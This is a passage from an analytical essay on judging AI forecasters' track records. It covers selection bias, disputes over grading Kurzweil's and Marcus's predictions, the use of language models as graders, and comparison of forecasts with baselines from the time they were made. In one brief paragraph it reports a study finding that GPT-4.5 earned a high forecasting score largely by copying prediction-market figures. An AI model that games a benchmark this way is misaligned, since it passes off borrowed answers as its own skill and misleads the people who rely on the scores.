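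Luu and Karnofsky disagree partly because they studied different people. People usually get onto lists of famous futurists by making exciting predictions, which are often wrong. In 2026, Luu reported a similar problem among sceptics in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*. He chose Zitron because he had seen people cite Zitron more than any other AI sceptic. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company", but its revenue rose from $135 billion in 2023 to $201 billion in 2025. Luu found Zitron wrong about nearly everything. He also quoted the programmer Michał Zalewski, who thinks people build large audiences by taking positions that leave no room for doubt. If Zalewski is right, the best-known believers and sceptics tend to be worse forecasters than their less famous colleagues.

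Arb and Luu also chose and graded predictions differently. Arb collected every prediction it could find, including dull ones that are more likely to come true. Luu's 7% for Kurzweil comes from grading a list on Wikipedia, but an earlier project that Karnofsky cites judged about half of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 to be at least weakly true. The gap between Luu's 7% for Kurzweil and Arb's 44% for Asimov may therefore partly reflect the different methods.

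Finally, Luu was looking for methods reliable enough to help people decide what to work on, while Karnofsky wanted to know whether long-range forecasting is hopeless. Karnofsky thought a hit rate of about half on hard questions was enough to take forecasts about AI seriously, though he admits there is no clear standard for what counts as "fine". A hit rate of 47% might be excellent or poor, depending on what other informed people would have predicted.

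Karnofsky's evidence shows that some thoughtful people made surprising long-range predictions that came true. But he studied only three writers, and choosing only Asimov or only Heinlein would have led to a very different conclusion. Luu's evidence is better for deciding whether to trust someone because they are a famous futurist.

### Sampling by rule

A study can use a rule to choose both the people and the statements. In *Are Talking Heads Blowing Hot Air?*, Donaldson, Doubleday and three other Hamilton College students tried this with American political commentators and politicians. They started with 22 widely read newspaper columnists and 36 people who had appeared at least five times on the main Sunday political shows. Two people were in both groups, which left 56. The students drew 25 at random, then added the columnist George Will because he was so prominent.

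For each columnist, the students read 20 randomly chosen columns from September 2007 to December 2008. They also read television transcripts, covering all of a person's appearances unless there were more than 20. They used a dictionary of predictive phrases to recognise predictions and rate how confident each one was. Because they chose the texts at random, they could not favour ones that contained famous successes or failures.

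The study covered 472 predictions by 26 people. Six people did significantly better than a coin flip, four did significantly worse, and the results for the other 16 were unclear. Some of those 16 may still be good forecasters, because there were only about 18 predictions per person. Someone with 18 predictions would need to get 14 right to show at the usual 5% level that they were better than a coin flip. A person who is normally right 70% of the time would manage that only about a third of the time.

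Liberals predicted better than conservatives, but the study covered an election season in which Democrats won the presidency and gained seats in Congress. A commentator who always expected Democrats to win would have looked skilled in 2008 but not in 2010, when Republicans took the House. Liberals still did better when the students removed predictions about the elections, but the elections may also have affected other events the commentators predicted, such as which laws Congress passed. The students said the result needed testing in other election seasons.

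The same method would work for people who write about AI. A researcher could number all of someone's posts from a given period, draw 20 at random, and extract the predictions before looking up what happened. But AI has advanced so quickly since 2020 that anyone who always predicts fast progress would do well. The researcher should also include earlier periods and subjects in which progress was slower than many people expected, such as self-driving cars.

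### How many forecasters went unnoticed?

Sampling takes weeks, and most readers want to know only whether to trust someone they have recently discovered. They can get a rough answer by estimating how many comparable forecasters there were and how many of them would have done as well by luck, as in the earlier example of 1,000 people guessing. Suppose that in 2026 you discover a blogger whose three surprising predictions from 2022 all came true.

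1. Ask how you found her. If you had been following only her since 2022, you did not select her from a crowd after the results were in. If someone recommended her because she had been right, the crowd includes everyone they might have recommended instead.
2. Look for other people who were making similar predictions in 2022. Use articles, forum discussions and conference programmes from that year, because later accounts mostly mention the winners. Include people who predicted the opposite, since you might now be reading about them if AI progress had stalled.
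3. Estimate how many people your search missed. Ecologists do this with fish by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. Suppose one search finds 40 forecasters and a separate search finds 30, including six from the first. The second search found 15% of the people in the first, so if it also found 15% of everyone, there were about 200. The true number is probably higher, because both searches will tend to find the best-known people.
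4. Count how many separate things she got right. If all three predictions followed from a belief that AI would improve quickly, treat them as one.
5. Find out how likely each event seemed in 2022, using forecasts from that time. If they were independent and each had a 20% chance, someone choosing such predictions at random would get all three right one time in 125.
6. Multiply that chance by the number of forecasters. With 200 people, we would expect 1.6 perfect records from luck alone, so finding one of them is no reason to think she has unusual skill.

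## Grading predictions after the fact

After choosing which predictions to count, a grader must decide which ones came true. Graders can disagree widely about this, even when they read the same book. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil described what life would be like in 2009, and people have since judged anywhere from 30% to 94% of it correct.

The two highest scores are Kurzweil's own. In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov suggested that seven of the predictions had failed. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), Kurzweil replied that he had made 108 predictions for 2009 and that 102 were correct or "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years. By October he was counting 147 predictions in the same book. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he rated 115 of them entirely correct, 12 essentially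 correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. His supporters usually quote a score of 86%, which counts the 127 predictions he rated entirely or essentially correct.

Stuart Armstrong, who has studied many AI forecasts, asked other people to grade Kurzweil's predictions. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) divided the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements, and nine volunteers rated them true, weakly true, weakly false, false or impossible to decide. A second group, from the website Youtopia, rated 171 of them. In 2020 Armstrong had 34 people rate 105 of the book's statements about 2019. They judged 12% true and about half false, with the rest in between.

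| Who graded | What they graded | True or nearly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 predictions for 2009 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 predictions for 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 172 statements about 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 171 of the same statements | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers, 2020 | 105 statements about 2019 | 24% | 65% |
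| Luu, 2022 | Wikipedia's list | 7% | – |

### Dividing a text into claims

Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use by 2009, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong's list split this into two statements, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true. Kurzweil therefore got 50% for the passage, even though its only interesting claim had failed. A grader who treated it as a single prediction would probably have marked it false.

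A grader who splits predictions into separate claims can also count one mistake several times. The volunteers in 2020 unanimously judged five statements false, all from Kurzweil's picture of virtual reality, in which people would make three-dimensional phone calls and have sex with simulated partners. If a text makes four correct claims and four more that depend on an invention nobody builds, its author scores 50% when a grader counts all eight claims separately and 80% when the grader counts the last four as one. A grader can report both figures.

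The volunteers gave their highest accuracy rating to the prediction that the human underclass would still be an issue in 2019. Armstrong defended it as less obvious than it looks, because many people in 1999 expected utopian changes. But in the earlier study he told volunteers not to penalize trivial predictions, which meant a forecaster could raise their score by adding easy claims. "Computers will get faster" would have counted as much as a correct prediction about intelligent roads.

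### Late arrivals and partial credit

Kurzweil argues that critics shouldn't mark a prediction wrong for being a few years late, because his book described decades rather than particular years. This is reasonable for a forecast made ten years ahead. Armstrong, who thought Kurzweil had forced many of his predictions into a ten-year format, allowed him two extra years, until 2011. Two years would be far too generous for a forecast about next year, so a grader should set the grace period in proportion to how far ahead the forecaster was looking.

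A predicted date that keeps getting later is a more serious problem. In 2001 Kurzweil predicted that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year, which would let people live indefinitely. The most recent version of the prediction that Luu found, from 2016, gave the date as 2029. Over those 15 years the deadline had moved 18 years later, so it was now 13 years away instead of ten.

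Some people think Kurzweil's predictions are basically right but come true late. One reader of the 2020 results gave a 15% chance that he is ten years early, and a 25% chance that he expects everything to happen twice as fast as it does. Both ideas imply that his predictions for 2009 should have come true by 2019, but they differ after that. Kurzweil's date for human-level AI is 2029. If he is ten years early, the true date is 2039, and if progress since 1999 has run at half the speed he expected, it is 2059. A reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* noticed that Kurzweil had been much more accurate about software than about hardware and biology, so we shouldn't apply one correction to everything. After AI's results in 2026, including a score of 94% on FrontierMath, 2059 looks much too late.

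Predictions can also come true late for unrelated reasons. Kurzweil expected most meetings and most teaching to be remote by 2019. Neither was true that year, but as another reader pointed out, both became true in 2020 because of the pandemic. Armstrong had told his volunteers to judge the predictions against 2019 only, so these later changes did not count in Kurzweil's favor.

Graders must also decide how to score partly right predictions. In the 2020 ratings, Kurzweil scores 12% if only "true" counts, 24% if "weakly true" also counts, and about 30% if each step on the five-point scale is worth a quarter of a point. Any of these figures can be reported honestly, but someone who publishes only one should say how it was calculated.

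### Words like "common"

Kurzweil predicted that three-dimensional chips would be commonly used by 2009. In January 2010 he said that many, if not most, new semiconductors were already 3D. By October he had narrowed the claim to most chips made for image sensors and microscopic mechanical devices. IEEE Spectrum called 3D chips a niche product, citing a 2008 market survey's forecast that they would make up 25% of the memory market and 6% of the rest even in 2015.

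Kurzweil also defended his prediction that there would be displays that project images directly onto the eye. A few such displays existed, and he pointed out that he had never said they would be common. Yet when he had predicted that something would be common, he counted a niche product as enough. If the word makes so little difference to his verdicts, readers in 1999 could learn very little from it.

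Armstrong told his volunteers to interpret such words as a reader in 1999 would have, and not to give Kurzweil the benefit of the doubt. He suggested thinking of a prediction as something you could profit from by believing it early. For example, a company that had relied on 3D chips being common by 2009 would have lost money.

Critics can also read predictions unfairly. One marked as false Kurzweil's prediction that most portable computers would have no keyboards, apparently thinking of laptops. Kurzweil has the stronger case, because the full passage describes devices that make phone calls, give directions and monitor the body, and by 2010 many phones, cameras and music players did lack alphabetic keyboards.

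IEEE Spectrum's article also suggests a good test for generous readings, which is whether the prediction, read that way, was already true when it was made. If it was, the reading leaves nothing to predict. In 2005 Kurzweil told an audience that computers would "disappear" by 2010, becoming so small that they would be part of our clothes and surroundings. Counting this as correct because of smartphones fails the test, because the BlackBerry smartphone came out in 2002, three years before he spoke.

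### Why Kurzweil's scores differ so much

Deadlines explain little of the gap between Kurzweil's 86% and the volunteers' 42%. Without credit for the 12 "essentially correct" predictions, he still gets 78%. The way the predictions were split into separate items explains a bit more. Armstrong's list had 25 more items than Kurzweil's. If all 25 were false and Kurzweil had graded the rest correctly, he would score 127 out of 172, or 74%. Unless the two lists differ in other ways, at least 32 of the 44 points arise because people judged the same statements differently.

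Some of this is leniency. The two groups of volunteers ended up 12 points apart, even though they worked from almost the same instructions and had nothing to gain from the result. Some of it may also be ignorance. A reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* suggested that volunteers may not know about technologies that already exist, while Kurzweil may think new technologies are more widespread than they are. The reader proposed showing volunteers Kurzweil's arguments and seeing how many verdicts changed. That would be a fair test, since Kurzweil wrote well over a hundred pages of arguments.

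Luu's 7% is harder to compare because he graded a different set of predictions. The 86% refers to Kurzweil's own list of 147 predictions from one book, while Luu graded the Wikipedia list that the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had cited in an article repeating the 86%. Luu was therefore mistaken when he wrote in 2026 that 7% was Kurzweil's accuracy on "the exact predictions he allegedly got 86% right". Luu also says he graded generously, giving futurists credit even when an event happened for a different reason from the one they gave, so the low score may be due more to the list than to how he graded it.

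Kurzweil mainly accuses his critics of selection bias. One listed three accurate predictions and five false ones, ignoring more than a hundred that Kurzweil considered correct. He is right to object, but the volunteers graded the whole set and still rated less than half of it true or weakly true. By their ratings, he was right roughly a third of the time for 2009 and a quarter for 2019. Armstrong thought even 30% was much better than chance, because these were not yes-or-no questions, and called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster who was very poor at assessing himself.

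### Writing the opposite of each prediction

In March 2024 Marcus posted seven predictions for that year, summarizing essays he had been writing since 2023. He later judged all seven "pretty much right on the money" in *Review of past predictions*. He noted a possible caveat for o3, a model that OpenAI had announced in December but not yet released. He also admitted that he had been "flat out wrong" to doubt that investors would give OpenAI another big round of funding.

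Marcus then asked Habryka for a critique. Habryka wrote the opposite of each prediction, considered which version fitted 2024 better, and gave each prediction a score from 0 to 1. The scores totaled 3.25 out of 7.

| Marcus's prediction for 2024 | Habryka's opposite | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 10 models at the level of GPT-4 | Fewer than 7, or more than 10 | 0.35 |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | A massive advance | 0 |
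| Price wars | Companies rarely have to cut prices to compete | 1 |
| Very little moat (lasting advantage) for anyone | Leading companies have a secure position | 0.8 |
| No robust solution to hallucinations | Not written out, as he thought the verdict obvious | 1 |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | Almost none, or among the fastest of any technology in US history | 0 |
| Modest profits, split 7 to 10 ways | Very low or very high profits, or very few or very many winners | 0.1 |

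Habryka counted more than 20 models, from over ten companies, on a list from Epoch AI. Marcus replied that there were only about two such models when he made the prediction, and that people were surprised to hear they would become widespread. Another reader thought both men were right about the people around them. Many AI researchers had expected dozens of such models by mid-2023, while Marcus's audience had not. Marcus would have been right if he had said "at least seven", but he also gave an upper limit.

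They disagreed most about the massive advance. Habryka gave Marcus no credit because 2024 brought reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and he considered them a bigger change than a GPT-5 would have been. Marcus said he had explicitly named GPT-5 as the yardstick when practically everyone thought it was imminent, and it had not arrived. Forecasts from the time support his claim that people expected it soon. In January 2024, a prediction market put the chance of GPT-5 coming out before 2025 at 76%.

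Half credit seems fair, because Marcus put two claims in one line. He was right, and deserves credit for being bold, if the words in brackets define a massive advance, but he was probably wrong if they are only examples. One reader noted that on Marcus's interpretation the verdict depends on what OpenAI calls its products, because the company could have named a reasoning model GPT-5. Marcus later wrote that the new models had improved in areas such as coding and mathematics, whereas GPT-4 had improved across the board. He would have a stronger case if he had put that condition in the prediction.

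When grading the prediction about profits, Habryka counted the chipmaker Nvidia, which was making enormous amounts of money. Marcus accused him of inventing his own definition, and a reader who disagreed with Marcus on other points sided with Marcus here. Marcus had been writing about companies that build models, most of which were losing money. If we give Marcus half credit here too, his total rises to 4.15. Habryka said 4 out of 7 would not be crazy, though he thought 5 would be a stretch.

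Habryka's method lets the grader choose the opposite of each prediction, and the argument about corporate adoption shows why this is a weakness. Marcus predicted modest adoption, so anything faster would contradict him, but Habryka's opposite required adoption to be among the fastest in US history, which he believed it was. Marcus answered that companies had tried AI without really adopting it, and other readers pointed out that nobody could yet know whether the adoption would last. One of them cited surveys in which business use grew by more than 70% a year, but fast growth from a low level can still leave the total modest. This prediction should probably have stayed ungraded for another year or two.

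Marcus called the critique "incredibly uncharitable" and said that similar nitpicking would make almost anyone's predictions look bad. He may be right, since Kurzweil's score fell by a similar amount when other people graded his predictions.

### Has deep learning hit a wall?

Marcus's best-known article is *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022). Critics treat it as one of the worst forecasts in AI, while Marcus called it "bang on" in most respects in *Five ways in which the last 3 months*. Writing out the opposite of its claims helps explain how both sides can be so confident.

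According to the title, deep learning was hitting a wall in March 2022. The opposite claim fits the next four years far better, since almost everything AI has achieved since then relies on deep learning.

Marcus is more cautious in the text. He wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits" and that we were "perhaps" approaching diminishing returns. These claims can't be graded because "may" and "perhaps" make them consistent with every possible outcome, as is the opposite claim that we may not be running into limits.

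Marcus now emphasizes a third claim, that scaling alone would not lead to AGI and researchers would need new techniques. So far the evidence fits this claim better than its opposite, because companies have developed new techniques, such as the training behind reasoning models. But most of these techniques are forms of deep learning.

The article recommended combining neural networks with symbols, meaning explicit rules and logic like those in ordinary software. Marcus counts the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 as a partial success for this idea because its developers used fixed rules to check some of its answers during training. On such a loose reading, hybrids had already succeeded before he wrote the article, which mentions that deep learning mastered Go and chess with some help from symbolic search. Kurzweil's prediction about disappearing computers has the same problem.

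Marcus also made many narrower claims by listing questions that models got wrong. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* says that in 2020 he published problems that GPT-2 got wrong, and GPT-3 solved most of them. He then published 15 that GPT-3 got wrong, and GPT-4 solved most of those. Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* quotes his answer to an earlier version of this criticism. He agreed that later models were more likely to get any given example right, but saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away. A grader can check whether a later model solves the examples, but can't check whether the underlying problem remains unless Marcus says what result would persuade him that it had gone.

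### Grading yourself by fixed rules

Self-grading is more credible when the forecaster sets the rules in advance and sticks to them. Benaich, the investor who forecast "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, usually does this. He and his co-authors end each annual State of AI Report with about ten predictions for the next year, each naming an event and a deadline. A year later, they publish a verdict on every prediction with a short justification, leaving the original wording unchanged.

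The State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025 that its authors have graded. That is a 48% success rate if only full hits count and 57% if a partial hit is worth half. The scoring rule matters most for the ten forecasts from 2025, the latest set. Two were hits and five were partial hits, so the authors score 20% or 45% under these rules, and 70% if every partial hit counts in full.

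They are strict about predictions that come true late. In 2018 they predicted that access to chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. They marked this as a miss in 2019, although chips were central to American export controls by 2022. Kurzweil would presumably have graded the same prediction as essentially correct.

The authors profit from a reputation for foresight, so readers have reason to be suspicious of the partial hits, as the authors themselves say. But the record doesn't look like an advertisement. An investor might be expected to hide poor judgement about investment, yet investment is tied with geopolitics as their worst subject, at 38%. (There are only four forecasts in each, so this may be bad luck.)

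The main thing missing is a probability for each forecast. The authors say that most of their forecasts concern unlikely events, which would make a 48% hit rate impressive. Nobody can check that claim from the verdicts alone, because a hit looks the same whether they thought the event was 10% or 90% likely.

On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In his seventh annual review, Brooks (2025) said he would change his rules slightly after that year. When a forecaster changes the rules, readers need to see the results under both the old and new rules.

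Marcus sorted his predictions for 2025 into high, medium and low confidence, which also helps with grading. But his score of sixteen out of seventeen covers only the high-confidence ones, which included predictions that copyright lawsuits would continue and that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce within the year. He gave no count for bolder medium-confidence predictions, such as his prediction that the valuations of major AI companies could well start to fall.

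### Language models as graders

A language model can grade thousands of statements in hours, a task few people have time to do by hand. In *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* (2026), a developer who posts as davegoldblatt had models extract 2,218 claims from the 474 posts Marcus had published on Substack since May 2022. Claude scored each claim against the evidence as of 2 March 2026. ChatGPT separately grouped the claims into 164 themes and checked them against AI companies' documents. The two sets of results were then combined.

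The developer concluded that Marcus was right more often than wrong where the evidence could be checked, and was most accurate about specific technical faults. The models rated 57% of his 120 claims about hallucinations as supported, and 41% of his 63 claims about an AI bubble as contradicted.

No human checked the verdicts. When a critic on Hacker News asked why the models had marked particular claims as supported, the developer conceded that Claude had stored its verdicts without reasons or sources, so nobody could audit them one by one. He now saw the data as closer to a structured first draft than a final judgement, and he had no clear answer to the worry that language models were judging claims about language models.

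Another commenter read the data and found that many supported claims were opinions or truisms, such as that a cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand. Many others are descriptions of AI at the time, not predictions. In February 2023, for example, Marcus said that driver-assistance systems only worked under easy conditions. Being right about that shows he understood the cars of 2023, but not that he can forecast. The 120 claims about hallucinations largely repeat one another, so they can't count as 120 separate successes. The project is therefore a useful index of what Marcus has said, but weak evidence of how well he predicts.

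Its verdicts also went out of date quickly. In November 2026 Marcus wrote that the AI bubble might finally have popped, after markets had, by his account, lost $2.5 trillion in a day. If the fall lasts, some of the contradicted claims about a bubble will look much better. His claims about what AI can't do may look worse, because models have become much more capable since March, especially in mathematics. A grader who repeated the project today would probably change many verdicts in both directions.

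Language models are often good at judging whether evidence supports a claim. In one set of tests on scientific claims, GPT models that reasoned step by step beat people in nearly all trials. But both people and models did about 10% worse at recognizing evidence that contradicted a claim, and two early reasoning models tended to label a claim false when they found it difficult. Graders like these could miss some failed predictions and unfairly lower the scores of people who make obscure predictions. Newer models probably do better overall, but anyone who uses them should still check whether they are biased toward one verdict.

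Models also disagree when grading the same prediction. In *AI predictions 2025 report card*, Taylor-Watt had three AI assistants grade the same forecasts with the same prompt, and they gave one forecast 7, 7 and 9 out of 10. He told the assistants in the prompt that the forecasts were his own, which may have raised the grades. Cotra's two assistants, Fable and Sol, disagreed about whether AI had ever organized a birthday party. Even if models agreed, that would be weak evidence that a grade is correct, because they are trained on many of the same web pages and can make the same mistakes.

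A model that grades old predictions usually has information about how things turned out. It needs this to determine whether an event happened, but hindsight can distort its judgement, as it does people's, of what a vague sentence meant in 1999 or how surprising the event would have seemed. Its training data may also include other people's opinions of the forecaster. Thousands of articles praise or mock Kurzweil and Marcus, and many repeat the 86% figure.

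One way to reduce these problems is to give a model only the original text, without the forecaster's name, and have it write a resolution criterion for each claim. A different model can then look up the outcomes and apply the criteria. Ideally, the first model's training data would end before the events, but no such model exists for a book from 1999.

People should also check a random sample. If human graders agreed with Claude on 80 out of 100 claims chosen at random from Marcus's 2,218, the rate of agreement across all the claims would probably be between 72% and 88%. This check would take a few days, and readers would learn far more from it than from grades from a second model.

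### A short procedure for graders

1. Write the rules before looking up any outcomes. Decide how to split the text, how late a prediction may be, what partial success is worth and what words such as "common" would have meant to a reader at the time.
2. Write the opposite of each claim, covering every outcome that would make the claim false. If both versions fit whatever happens, leave the claim out and say how many you left out.
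3. Check whether each claim was already true when the person made it, on the reading you plan to use.
4. Give the claims in random order to at least three graders, including one who likes the forecaster and one who doesn't. Have them work separately and record their evidence for each verdict.
5. Let the forecaster reply, and then let the graders change their verdicts. Publish both sets.
6. Report the range of scores and name the claims that caused the most disagreement. In the 2020 study of Kurzweil, the volunteers disagreed most about whether computing was so widespread that a student without a computer was "rarely an issue".

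## Comparing a record with what others expected at the time

We can learn little about skill from a hit rate, even a fairly graded one, until we know how hard the predictions were. Marcus's 16 out of 17 for 2025 looks much better than the State of AI Report's 48%, but some of his predictions were safe, and the State of AI Report says it mostly predicts unlikely events. To compare the two records, we need to measure each against a baseline from the time its predictions were made.

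### How a 40% hit rate can beat 90%

Suppose Dana and Farah each make 20 independent predictions. Dana gives each of hers a 90% chance, and 18 come true. Farah gives each of hers a 40% chance, and eight come true. Other informed people also gave each of Dana's events a 90% chance, but they gave each of Farah's only 10%.

| | Hit rate | Brier score | Other people's Brier score | Improvement on other people |
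|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 90% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0% |
| Farah | 40% | 0.24 | 0.33 | 27% |

Dana has the higher hit rate and the better Brier score, but everyone else already believed what she predicted, so the odds rule gives her a ratio of exactly 1 against the baseline. Farah realized that some unlikely-looking events were four times as likely as people thought. Her ratio is about 500 to 1 in her favour (4⁸ for the hits times (2/3)¹² for the misses).

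Raw Brier scores are therefore a poor way to compare people who answered different questions. The same problem affects ForecastBench, a test of how well AI models forecast real events, because new models answer different questions from old ones. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger correct for this by estimating how difficult each question was, partly from how badly prediction markets did on it. Forecasters then lose less for failing on hard questions and gain less for succeeding on easy ones.

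Bastani and colleagues also found a model that had done well by copying a baseline. They had shown some models the market's forecast for each question, and GPT-4.5, the best-scoring model at the time, matched it exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Its median difference from the market was half a percentage point. A commentator who repeats Metaculus forecasts could build an impressive record the same way.

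### Where to find a baseline

The simplest baseline is a trend line that uses only data available when the person made the forecast. In January 2026, for example, Cotra predicted on Planned Obsolescence that the top score on Epoch AI's index of AI ability, which combines 37 tests, would be 169 at the end of the year. The top score was then 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so extending the trend for a year also gave about 169. If she turns out to be right, she deserves the same credit as anyone else who trusted the trend.

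Forecasting platforms are a better baseline for events that have no trend. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analyses 111 questions about AI that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019, 69 of which had clear answers by June 2023. Someone who says they foresaw AI progress in those years can compare their forecasts with Metaculus's. Platforms are usually a demanding baseline. *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports an analysis of about a million resolved questions in which crowds' probabilities generally matched how often events happened, though the probabilities were biased in some of the most consequential areas. As with AlphaGo, the right comparison is the crowd's forecast on the day the person spoke.

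Surveys of experts can cover questions that never appeared on a forecasting platform, but the comparison depends on who was surveyed. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, AI experts in a 2022 tournament gave a 21% chance to the score that AI later reached on a mathematics test called MATH, and superforecasters gave it 9%. Someone who said 40% would have beaten both groups, giving the result about 1.9 times the probability that the experts did and about 4.3 times the probability that the superforecasters did.

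The same institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, since 2025. It regularly asks computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, superforecasters and members of the public for numerical forecasts about AI. It sometimes repeats a question, which shows how opinion changes. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the share of experts who thought AI would most likely prove comparable to "the technology of the century", such as electricity, rose from 38% to 53%. A forecast made in 2025 should be compared with the earlier figure.

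Most of LEAP's questions are still open, but one set of near-term forecasts soon looked too low. In spring 2026, panellists forecast the longest software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, as measured by METR. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This exceeded the public's median and was within half an hour of the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

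LEAP's experts seem at first to have done better on mathematics. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. AI solved one in 2026. But a constant 6% chance each year amounts to about a 60% chance over 15 years, so many of these experts may have been very surprised that it happened so soon. Anyone who predicted in 2025 that this would happen within a year or two deserves far more credit than a comparison with the 60% suggests.

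Using a number from a survey also requires reading the original question. *Introducing LEAP* said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. A reader objected that the panellists had instead been asked what share of the panel would later choose the rapid scenario as the best description of events. Someone who is 90% sure that progress will be moderate may still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid.

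### What people expected of 2025

The best baseline for recent AI progress comes from a survey that the website AI Digest opened in December 2024. Epoch AI later analysed the answers of the 421 respondents, most of whom found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. About three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

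They forecast five test scores, AI revenue and public concern for the end of 2025. They could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The last column shows how many of those ranges contained it.

| Question | Value at the time | Median forecast | Result | Ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, where an expert's solution scores 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
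| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 72% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% | 77% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (annual rate) | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

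The respondents were almost exactly right about two of the tests, too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, and too pessimistic about the others. Those who expected very high scores on SWE-bench Verified argued that AI companies were working hard to improve them, and that once scores start rising, they usually approach the maximum quickly. Epoch AI still finds these arguments reasonable and thinks the shortfall may have been chance. On Cybench, some respondents did not extrapolate the trend. Others expected companies not to publish high scores, because a model that does well at cybersecurity contests could also help hackers.

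The respondents' least accurate forecast was for revenue. As Cotra found with her own forecast, the survey's starting figure was out of date; the correct figure was about $6.4 billion. But most of the error came from underestimating growth, since many respondents expected revenue to double or triple and it grew about 4.8-fold.

Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the risks from its models. The median estimate was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. These medians have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time, though three events are too few to show much.

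### Who can claim credit for 2025?

The typical respondent expected a bigger rise on SWE-bench Verified than the one that occurred, so the rise doesn't prove the foresight of someone who wrote in December 2024 that AI would get much better at coding. To beat the median forecast, that person would have had to predict a score between 74% and 88%. A forecast of 95% would have missed by twice as much as the median, and a forecast of 72%, meaning no improvement, would have missed by only two points more than the median.

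Credit for revenue forecasts is easier to earn. A person who forecast $25 billion was too low by $5.4 billion, but the median respondent was too low by $14.4 billion. A sceptic who said that AI companies would struggle to find customers earns little credit for 2025, even if those companies were still losing money, because sales grew much faster than a group of AI enthusiasts expected.

A forecaster can make large errors and still rank well when scored relative to others. Cotra's revenue forecast was far too low, and she overestimated most of the test scores, but she came third in the whole survey. Her revenue forecast did little to lower her rank because most other respondents' forecasts were also too low.

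The date of each forecast matters too. A week after Cotra answered, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best reported score on FrontierMath from 2% to about 24%. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Kokotajlo, who works there, came 41st out of 413. Among the 138 people who also answered before the announcement, he came eighth. The second ranking is fairer, because the other 275 people could take into account the o3 result, which he couldn't have known. He did worst on RE-Bench, where he expected faster progress than occurred.

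The AI Futures Project suggests that, on a naive reading of the survey, we are roughly on track for human-level AI in 2030, because the median respondent expected it then and the group was about right on the tests. But respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 forecast the tests slightly better than those who expected it sooner, and the difference is small enough to be chance. We therefore can't tell from the accuracy of the 2025 test forecasts which group is right about when human-level AI will arrive.

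These respondents are also a tougher baseline than the public, because they followed AI closely and expected fast progress. Todd compared several groups' forecasts over the 18 months to October 2026. The public and superforecasters underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks you would have done well to assume that what the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months. A forecaster who slightly underestimated progress could therefore look excellent compared with the superforecasters but ordinary compared with the company leaders.

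Results so far suggest that forecasts for 2026 were more often too low. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the longest software task that AI could complete half the time was 24 hours, up from just under five. She wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that by early March this already seemed clearly too conservative. She also expected a score of about 80% on FrontierMath's original problems by December, and Todd gives the September score as 94%. If both figures cover the same problems, her forecast was too low but much closer than Todd's, which was 32%. But she made hers months after he made his, so she had seen more of the trend.

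Nobody can grade Cotra's revenue forecast of $110 billion until December's sales are known. AI Digest's survey for 2026 closed in January and should provide a fuller comparison once the year ends.

### Asking an AI what it would have predicted

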